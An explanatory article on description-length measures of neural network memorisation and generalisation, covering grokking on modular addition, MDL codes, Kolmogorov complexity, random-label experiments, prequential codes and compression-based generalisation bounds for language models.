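# Description-length measures of generalisation and memorisation in neural networks

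## Memorising, generalising and counting bits

A description-length measure gives the number of bits needed to state a trained neural network, or what it computes, exactly under some fixed code. Researchers use such measures to study whether a network has stored the answers or works by the rule behind them, which its score on the training data cannot show. The idea, which predates neural networks, is that a rule is usually shorter than the list of cases it covers, so a network that works by a rule should have a shorter description than one that works by a list. Whether this holds in practice depends a great deal on how one counts the bits.

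### Training error and test error

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of training examples closer to the right answers. A loss function measures how far off the outputs are. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions of training risk, which is the average loss over the training examples, and test risk, which is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. If the loss counts wrong answers, these are the training error and the test error. Training lowers the training error directly, but estimating the test error requires trying the network on examples held back from training.

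Addition modulo 113 shows how much memorising and generalising can differ. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the design behind language models) on 20% of them, or 2,554 pairs, leaving 10,215 out of training. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 58 comes after 57.

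A network can reach perfect training accuracy on this task by either memorising or generalising. A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training examples one by one and does little or no better than chance (1 in 113, or 0.9%) on unseen examples. A generalising solution fits the training examples through a rule that also holds on unseen ones. The network has more than enough weights for either, with about 227,000 in its matrices, or 89 for every training pair.

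DeMoss and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same kind of data, with and without regularisation, meaning extra penalties and noise that restrain the weights during training. With regularisation, the networks eventually answered the unseen pairs correctly, while without it they fitted the training pairs perfectly but never generalised. Training may also fail to find a rule that exists. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on a dozen such operations. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the training budget even when it saw 95% of the table. They remark that to such a model "the data is effectively random".

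Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed what a rule can look like inside a network. They analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. The network turns each of the two inputs, a and b, into the sines and cosines of several angles, each a multiple of 2π/113 times the input. Its middle layers combine these using the identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which amounts to adding the angles. For every candidate answer c, the last layer computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is largest when c is the right answer. The network does this at five frequencies and adds the results, so that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing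 everything except the five lowered it by 70%. This is good evidence that the weights implement the rule and do not merely correlate with it. The analysis took a great deal of manual work on one tiny network, which is a large part of why a single number that could distinguish generalisation from memorisation is appealing.

### Grokking and double descent

Two phenomena recur in experiments on this question, and both concern test error that moves in ways training error does not reveal.

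Grokking, named by Power and colleagues, is a rise in test accuracy from near chance to near perfect long after training accuracy has become perfect. In their best-known run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached close to perfect training accuracy before step 1,000. It showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and its accuracy on the unseen half came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The delay is longest when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise, and with more data training and test accuracy rise together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in models other than neural networks, including linear regression.

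In double descent, test error falls, rises near the point where the model can just fit the training data, and falls again as the model grows or trains longer. Belkin and colleagues named the pattern, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the observation back about three decades before them. In one of Belkin and colleagues' experiments, on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, the peak was at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in larger image and translation networks, over training time as well as model size. It is strongest when some training labels are wrong. Past the peak, every model has a training error of about zero, yet the larger ones do better on new data, so ranking models by how few parameters they have puts them in the wrong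 order.

### The two-part code

The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns "prefer the shorter explanation" into arithmetic. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, credit it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, which also introduced its oldest form, the two-part code. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit data D to a receiver. The sender first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data with the help of H. MDL prefers the hypothesis with the smallest total,

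L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number of bits for the data once the receiver has the hypothesis.

Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that there is only one reasonable choice of code for the data part. If the hypothesis gives an outcome probability p, encoding that outcome takes −log₂ p bits. A certain outcome takes 0 bits, one with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one of 113 equally likely answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. Bits are a natural unit for this subject because cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a classifier, is the same quantity averaged over the examples and measured in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

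Suppose the sender and receiver both have the list of 2,554 training pairs, and the receiver lacks only the answers. With no hypothesis, sending the answers takes 2,554 × 6.82, or about 17,400 bits. The sender could instead transmit a lookup table as the hypothesis. The answers then need no further bits, but the table contains exactly those answers, so it takes 17,400 bits itself. This moves the bits from L(D|H) to L(H) without changing the total. DeMoss and colleagues make the general point that a model that only stores its data has not compressed it.

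A short program needs fewer bits. The Python line `def f(a, b): return (a + b) % 113` has 33 characters, which take 264 bits at 8 bits each, and the data need no further bits once the program is given. The program also gives the other 10,215 answers, although the description length doesn't take them into account. A table of 39 answers is longer than the program, so MDL selects the program when there are at least 39 examples and the table when there are fewer.

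Some solutions fall between memorising and generalising. Addition does not depend on the order of the inputs, so a table needs only one entry for a pair and its mirror image. When the training set is a random fifth of the pairs, this makes about 250 entries redundant and shrinks the table by a tenth, to about 15,700 bits. The table can also answer about a fifth of the unseen pairs, those whose mirror image was in the training set.

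| What the sender transmits | Bits | Unseen pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Table of the training answers | about 17,400 | about 1% (guessing) |
| Table that ignores the order of a and b | about 15,700 | about 20% |
| Program for the rule | a few hundred | 100% |
| Raw weights of a one-layer transformer | about 7 million | about 1% or about 100% |

In the last row, about 227,000 weights at 32 bits each come to about 7 million bits, roughly 400 times the size of the table of answers that the network was supposed to improve on. The figure is the same for a network that memorises and one that has learned the rule, because it depends only on the number of weights and the precision at which they are stored. If we applied MDL literally, we should reject both networks and send the answers as they are.

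The problem is the choice of code for H. Grünwald calls this the weak spot of the two-part method in general, because a fixed hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another, which leaves the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". The problem is severe for networks. Thirty-two bits per weight is a convention of computer hardware, and storing the same weights at 16 bits would halve L(H), probably with little effect on the network's answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes such direct codes for the parameters of deep networks as highly inefficient. One alternative it uses is a code that never transmits the weights.

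Putting the file through an ordinary compressor does not help much. DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the weights at many points during training. The compressed size hardly changed as the networks went from random weights to memorising and then, in the regularised runs, to generalising. It dipped slightly around step 1,000, when the regularised networks generalised, but the curve would look flat on the scale of their other plots. Their explanation is that most of the digits in a trained weight are noise, left over from the random start and the randomness of training, and noise does not compress. They saw a clear difference only after coarse-graining, which means rounding and simplifying the weights as far as possible while keeping the change in training loss within a set limit. A useful measure has to pick out the difference between a few hundred bits and about seventeen thousand in a file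 of seven million.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to avoid the arbitrary choice of code by allowing every possible description and taking the shortest. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts. Grünwald illustrates it with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. A string that repeats 0001 has a very short program, a loop with a counter. A string from tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. A string with four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern falls in between.

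The choice of general-purpose programming language changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings, essentially because a program in one language can be run in another by adding an interpreter. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones. The 264 bits for modular addition, for example, exclude the Python interpreter, which the receiver must already have. The comparison with the lookup table still holds because the table could use the same interpreter.

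Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, cannot be computed in general, but compression gives an upper bound. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so their joint length is at least the Kolmogorov complexity, and a better compressor gives a tighter bound. No comparable method gives a lower bound. If a compressor fails to shorten a file, the file may have no pattern, or it may have a pattern that the compressor cannot detect. For example, a short program can generate any number of digits of π, but a compressor that relies on repeats and uneven frequencies finds nothing to use in them. A small compressed size therefore proves that a network is simple, but a large one is only weak evidence that it is complex.

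Even an exact value of Kolmogorov complexity might not separate memorising from generalising networks on modular addition. DeMoss and colleagues expect a network that implements a simple pattern to have low complexity and one that memorises random labels to have high complexity. This must be true for random labels, because they have no short description and can be read off the network. But the answers in modular addition follow a rule, so a training script with a fixed random seed can build its own training set and print the final weights. A script of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits, far below 7 million, and switching off the regularisation changes only a few characters. The script therefore gives almost the same upper bound for the memorising network as for the generalising one. To separate the two on this task, a measure needs a code that doesn't allow every possible program and in which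 a stored table takes more bits than a rule. Practical MDL generally restricts the code in this way. Grünwald describes it as choosing a description method narrow enough for the shortest description to be computable but broad enough to capture many of the regularities one cares about.

### Weights, function and data

Writers use "the complexity of a network" to mean at least three different description lengths, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from confusing them.

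The length of the weights is the number of bits needed to state the numbers in the file. Many of these bits make no difference to what the network does. For example, the transformer above has 512 units in its middle layer, and reordering them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change any output. Specifying one order takes about 3,900 bits, which carry no information about addition.

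The length of the function is the number of bits needed to specify the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of implementation. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as the length of the shortest hypothesis that produces the function, so if many weight settings compute the same function, only the one with the shortest description counts. The paper proves that minimising a two-part code over all hypotheses gives the same result as minimising it over functions, with each function described by its shortest hypothesis. A description of a network's weights can be much longer than the function they compute. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 3,216 parameters on addition modulo 67. They showed that it uses the same method as a construction with 20 trained parameters, which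 starts from inputs already placed on a circle. In practice nobody can search all weight settings for the one with the shortest description, so measuring the weights that training produced gives an upper bound on the length of the function.

The length of the data given the network, L(D|H), is the training loss in bits. It is the easiest term to measure but the least informative about whether a network has memorised or generalised. In the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, the loss on unseen pairs was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per pair. At that rate, encoding all 12,769 answers would take less than a hundredth of a bit. A memorising network can also encode its 2,554 training answers in close to zero bits. When a theorem bounds test error by training error plus a term for description length, any distinction between the two networks therefore has to come from the description of the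 network itself.

The length of the function also depends on the set of inputs. On the 2,554 training pairs, a memorising and a generalising network give the same answers, so the shortest description of those answers is the 33-character program in both cases. Their answers differ only on the other 10,215 pairs, where the generalising network continues the rule and the memorising network gives mostly wrong answers that may have no simple pattern. A measure that uses only the training inputs and the answers to them will give both networks the same score. Telling them apart requires information about how the weights produce the answers, or about what the network does on inputs outside the training set.

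## Networks trained on random labels

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, because there is no rule to find. Random labels are therefore a good first test for a measure of complexity, since we know in advance that a network that fits them has memorised. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on random labels in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

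### The same network fits both sets of labels

Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so random guessing gets 10% right. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same architecture and training settings. The first two networks in the table are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. The figures are for training without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

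| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

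Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy, where chance is 0.1%. With weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training), the network still reached 91.18% training accuracy on random labels. Regularisation prevented memorisation in one case, when the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

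A measure fixed by the architecture, such as the number of weights, therefore cannot distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A theorem that bounds this gap using only the architecture and the number of examples must hold in both cases, so the bound must be at least 90 points. Such a bound is useless for the network trained on true labels, because even random guessing has an error of 90%.

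Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to the standard tools of learning theory. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best network in a class can match random labels on the training inputs, averaged over many draws of the labels. Their experiment suggests that it is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks, which is too high to give a useful bound on generalisation error. The VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way, has the same problem. They also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, this is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. Uniform stability, the most that replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss, depends on the training algorithm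 but not on the labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, random labels would produce a high training error. They do not, so the class isn't simple, even though networks trained on true labels generalise. The network that training finds on true labels may still be simple, but only a measure that depends on the weights or the data can determine whether it is.

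### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, put such a measure to the random-label test. They start with a network of D weights at random values θ₀ and draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns. Both stay fixed. Training adjusts only a list z of d numbers, and the network's weights are

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

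They repeat this with increasing d until the network reaches 90% of the baseline performance, usually that of a network trained normally. That value of d is the intrinsic dimension. In their toy example, 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten constraints. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. Training succeeds once d reaches 10.

The measure also provides a way to encode a solution. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from two random seeds, so the sender only has to transmit the seeds and z, which takes about 32d bits at standard precision. Li and colleagues therefore treat d as an upper bound on the solution's description length, up to a factor of 32.

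"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" reports results for a network with 959,610 weights, trained on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The network's intrinsic dimension was 750 with the true labels and 190,000 with shuffled labels, or roughly 24,000 bits against 6.1 million. The measurement with true labels used validation accuracy as its criterion, while the one with shuffled labels used training accuracy, because validation accuracy stays at chance when the labels are random. The 250-fold difference in intrinsic dimension is far too large for this change in criterion to explain.

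The individual numbers are harder to interpret. A plain list of 50,000 random digit labels takes 166,000 bits, and the subspace code uses about 37 times as many. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the optimiser and the chosen tolerance. In its experiments, removing most of a network's weights and retraining the rest often achieved a low loss with fewer trainable parameters than training in a random subspace.

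There is also no threshold of intrinsic dimension above which a network must be memorising. When Li and colleagues applied one fixed reordering of the pixels to every image, the intrinsic dimension of a small convolutional network rose from 290 to 1,400, although the labels still followed a rule. A network of 1.25 million weights trained on ImageNet with true labels had an intrinsic dimension above 500,000, which is more than was needed to memorise shuffled labels for all of MNIST. Dividing the intrinsic dimension by the number of training examples helps to distinguish memorising from learning a rule. This gives 3.8 dimensions per label for MNIST with shuffled labels, between 0.4 and 1 for ImageNet, and 0.015 for MNIST with true labels.

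Even this ratio depends on the size of the dataset. Memorising a tenth of the shuffled digits took 18 numbers per label, half of them took 5.2, and the full set took 3.8. Li and colleagues suggest that part of what the network learns is used for all the memorised examples, but they say the best interpretation is unclear. Separate evidence indicates that networks trained on random labels learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training networks on random labels first sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when they were then trained on new images with real labels.

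### Why random labels cannot be compressed

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, treat a classifier as a way to send labels to a receiver who already has the images. If there are K classes and the sender uses the same number of bits for each, n labels take n log₂ K bits. This is 199,000 bits for the 60,000 labels in the full MNIST training set and 166,000 for CIFAR-10.

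No code can reliably encode n random labels from K classes in noticeably fewer than n log₂ K bits. There are Kⁿ possible sequences of labels, all equally likely, and each needs its own message. There are fewer than 2ᵐ binary messages shorter than m bits, so if m is δ bits below n log₂ K, they can encode at most a fraction 2^(−δ) of the sequences. For CIFAR-10, where n log₂ K is about 166,000 bits, the chance of saving more than about 20 bits is at most about one in a million. This holds for every code fixed before the labels are drawn, including codes that use the images.

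The argument gives a lower bound on the description length of a network, which is usually unavailable. Once a network fits all 50,000 random labels with near certainty, describing the labels given the network takes almost no bits. Describing the network itself must then take at least about 166,000 bits, or the combined description would be shorter than the limit. The small Inception network can easily hold this much information, which is only a tenth of a bit per weight.

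### The variational code

Many weights can change slightly without affecting the predictions, so sending them at full precision wastes bits. The variational code avoids this by describing a probability distribution over weights instead of exact values. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a distribution α, and the sender chooses another, β, that fits the data. The code length is

KL(β‖α) + the expected number of bits for the labels, with weights drawn from β.

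The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β is from α. It is zero when the two are equal and increases as β concentrates on a narrower range of weights.

Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST to minimise the total code length of the weights and the labels. On true labels, the total fell below the length of a code that gives every label the same length, and about half of it described the weights. On random labels, the total settled at the length of that equal-length code, and none of it described the weights. They conclude that no learning occurred on the random labels.

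But this conclusion applies only to networks trained on the variational objective. With ordinary training, the same architecture fits the random labels, and by the counting argument its weights then need about 199,000 bits. The variational run avoided memorising because storing a random label takes as many bits as it saves. The result shows that memorising random labels has no benefit under MDL, but it doesn't measure the description length of a network that has memorised them.

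### The prequential code

The prequential code sends the labels in blocks and never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender transmits the first block of labels with an equal-length code. Both then train the same network on that block, and the sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until every label has been sent. The receiver then has all the labels and can train the same final network as the sender.

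Suppose twelve labels, each from one of four classes, are sent in blocks of four. A fixed-length code takes 2 bits per label, or 24 bits in total. If the labels follow a rule, the network might give each correct label a probability of 0.5 after training on the first block and 0.9 after the second. If the labels are random, it might memorise each block and give all four classes equal probability on new examples. Or it might be overconfident, giving 0.97 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others, but be right only a quarter of the time.

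| Labels sent | Rule | Random labels, equal probabilities | Random labels, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 8 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| 5 to 8 | 4 bits | 8 bits | 20 bits |
| 9 to 12 | 0.6 bits | 8 bits | 20 bits |
| Total | 12.6 bits | 24 bits | 48 bits |

In all three columns, the network may fit every label it has already seen, but this does not in itself shorten the code, because each label is encoded using a network that has not yet trained on it.

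Blier and Ollivier compared this code with others on true labels. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits, and "over" marks rows that count only the weights and omit the bits still needed to encode the labels.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length for every class | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
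| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Elsewhere in the paper the variational results are slightly worse, at 24.1 thousand bits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With either set of results, the prequential code is five or six times shorter than the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training minimises its own code length directly. Blier and Ollivier leave the reason open. The prequential code is inefficient at first because large networks predict badly when trained on only the first few blocks. Their best CIFAR-10 network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the equal-length code after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for the extra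 bits it had used earlier. Switching between models during transmission reduces this early inefficiency.

These results show that a network with millions of weights can compress its training labels. They are weaker evidence that short descriptions explain generalisation, because a prequential code length is a sum of losses on examples the network has not yet been trained on. Blier and Ollivier say that the code is efficient because the model generalises at each stage.

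### A score for a training procedure

A prequential code scores a training procedure on a dataset, not a finished set of weights. It therefore cannot use the weights alone to compare two transformers that both fit the modular addition table, one by memorising it and the other by using a rule. Computing their code lengths would require rerunning each training procedure on increasingly large parts of the data. Intrinsic dimension has the same limitation, because measuring it requires training a new network in each subspace. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add that the prequential length also depends on the order of the examples.

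Several recent papers try to estimate the description length of the final network by taking the description length of the labels and subtracting the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has that network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) pictures the difference as the area between the learning curve and its final level. For random labels, the estimate depends on which loss one subtracts.

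Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final network's loss on the training labels and call the result the regret. Donoway and colleagues subtract its loss on an equal number of held-out examples and call the result the excess description length. The regret includes everything the network has stored, while the excess includes only what helps on new examples. If the labels in the worked case follow a rule and the final network gives correct labels a probability of 0.99 on both training and new examples, the regret and the excess are both about 12.4 bits. If the labels are random and the final network has memorised them but gives every label equal probability on new examples, the regret is about 24 bits and the excess is 0. In the overconfident case, the excess is −12 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is non-negative on average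 only if training steps do not, on average, make the model worse on new data, and they list memorising at the expense of generalisation as a possible exception.

The two quantities differ by the number of examples times the gap between test loss and training loss. Comparing them identifies a memorising procedure, but computing both requires measuring the test loss.

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the final weights, measured under the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces. Their proof needs a condition that can fail when the weights almost uniquely identify the labels, as in strong memorisation. For a deterministic procedure, this failure matters little if the fit is nearly perfect, because the regret can fall short of the description length by at most the final training loss in bits, on average. This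 limit holds because the weights cannot contain more information about the labels than the labels themselves do, and the prequential code transmits all the information in the labels.

They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout and random seed. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. A direct estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error. Part of the regret's correlation follows from its definition. The regret adds up losses on new examples and subtracts the final training loss, so its last and largest blocks nearly measure the gap.

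### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply similar ideas to datasets. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E is the average over possible draws of X. The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

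Random labels have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every class equal probability is optimal. A network that has memorised one set of random labels contains 166,000 bits about them, but these bits don't help predict another set, so the best program leaves them out. Pseudorandom numbers have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can generate them from a short seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, these numbers have nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

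The simple estimate of epiplexity is again the area under the loss curve above the final loss. A more rigorous one, requential coding, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the divergence between their predictions. The simple estimate is typically larger, but the two correlate well across datasets. Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity for choosing training data, and its value is the same whether a particular network has memorised that data or learned its structure.

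### When memorising lowers test error

Memorising may be more useful on real datasets than on random labels, because real datasets contain examples that are rare but not random. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorising for individual examples. A training algorithm memorises an example's label if the model gets it right after training on that example but would probably get it wrong if the example had been left out. A network can therefore memorise some examples and handle the rest by a rule. Zhang and colleagues found such mixtures when they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

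Feldman argues that a model may need to memorise some training examples to get close to the lowest achievable test error, because many kinds of example are too rare to learn in any other way. Suppose a tenth of all pictures belong to 5,000 equally rare kinds, and the training set has 50,000 pictures. Each rare kind then has one training picture on average, and about 37% of them have exactly one. Those kinds make up about 3.7% of all pictures, so memorising their single training pictures can raise test accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points, if new pictures of the same kind are similar enough to the memorised ones.

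Memorising the label of a picture unlike any other barely shortens the total description, because storing the label in the network takes about as many bits as it saves when sending the labels. The network with the shortest description may therefore not be the one with the lowest test error. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

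Training cannot reliably separate the single examples worth storing from the rest. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare kind are statistically indistinguishable at that stage. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can lower performance when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

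## Short descriptions and test error: bounds, a proof and a training objective

A short description limits how far test error can exceed training error, though it does not guarantee the lowest test error. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by luck.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one source, and the loss on each lies between 0 and 1, as it does when it counts wrong answers. Take a single hypothesis h, fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its test risk exceeds its training risk by more than ε is at most

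e^(−2nε²).

Training picks a hypothesis after seeing the data, so we need a limit that holds for every hypothesis at once. Choose a code in advance, in which h takes L(h) bits, and allow h a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(h)). If no codeword is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all hypotheses is at most 1, so the probability of a failure anywhere is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L(h)) gives

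ε = √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The factor ln 2 converts bits to nats. A compressed file of K bits does not mark where it ends, and announcing its length takes about 2 log₂ K more bits. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

test risk ≤ training risk + √((K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The derivation does not depend on how training works. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that do machine-learning research. If an agent's result depends on the validation data only through one of M possible messages, log₂ M bits are enough to describe the result.

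For a hypothesis with no training errors, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a bound without the square root. A hypothesis with test error ε fits all n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε). The same steps then lead to

test error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where K now includes any bits needed to mark the end.

The table shows both bounds for addition modulo 113 with 2,554 training pairs, leaving out the small terms. The 800-bit program stands for a less compact way of writing the rule.

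| Description | Bits | Square-root bound | Zero-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-character program | 264 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Longer program | 800 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Table that ignores the order of a and b | 15,700 | 1.46 | 4.3 |
| Table of the training answers | 17,400 | 1.54 | 4.7 |
| Raw weights of the transformer | about 7 million | about 31 | about 2,000 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out and is called vacuous. The square-root bound is below 1 only for descriptions shorter than about 7,400 bits, and the zero-error bound only for descriptions shorter than about 3,700 bits.

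More data would not lower the square-root bound for the table of answers. Each new example adds log₂ 113 bits to the table, so the bound is √(ln 113 / 2), or 1.54, for any n. The program stays the same length, so its bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With two classes, a table of answers gives a bound of 0.59, which is still worse than the 0.5 error from guessing. No code can reliably shorten random labels, so the bound cannot guarantee low test error for a network that has memorised them.

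The bound is only an upper limit on test error, so a large value does not imply high error. The transformer that has learned modular addition makes almost no errors, yet the bound computed from its raw weights is 31. A large value may mean that the network has memorised, or only that the code is inefficient. The bound is therefore useful only with a good code, which DeMoss and colleagues tried to find for grokking networks. Yang and colleagues note that the theory does not specify how to measure the description length, and derive a version of the bound that uses the prequential regret.

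### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token. A model that gives equal probability to each of the about 50,000 tokens in the GPT-2 vocabulary has a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound on the loss is useful only if it is lower than that.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first such bounds. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so they counted each document as one example. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability near zero. They therefore mixed each prediction with a small share α of even guessing over the V tokens:

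p = (1 − α) × p_model + α/V.

This keeps the loss below log₂(V/α) bits. The square-root term in the bound is multiplied by the range of the loss, so a larger α shrinks that term but makes the predictions worse.

Shortening the description was harder. When they trained GPT-2 small (124 million weights) normally and then compressed it, the bound was 70.76 bits per token. They therefore trained new models in a form designed for short descriptions, which they call SubLoRA. It combines the random subspace of Li and colleagues with low-rank adaptation, which changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. The sender then transmits only the random seeds and a short list of rounded numbers. This lowered the bound to 12.12 bits per token.

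The compressed model often produced ungrammatical text, and its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token. The normally trained model had a vacuous bound but a much lower loss of 4.35 bits per token.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) avoided retraining by counting tokens instead of documents. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on the ones before it. A dataset has far more tokens than documents, so the bound remains useful even when the model's description is much longer. They could therefore compress the model enough with quantisation alone, which rounds each weight to one of a few values.

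| Model | Examples counted | Compression | Bound (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M weights | Documents | After normal training | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124M | Documents | SubLoRA | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 variant, 849M | Documents | SubLoRA | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124M | Tokens | Quantised after training | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774M | Tokens | Quantised after training | 10.47 | 15.62 |
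| LLaMA2, 7B | Tokens | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70B | Tokens | 2 bits per weight | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token-level bounds limit only the expected loss when the next token is drawn afresh after a context that already occurs in the data, not the loss on new contexts. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model cannot do well on this measure just by repeating what followed in the training text.

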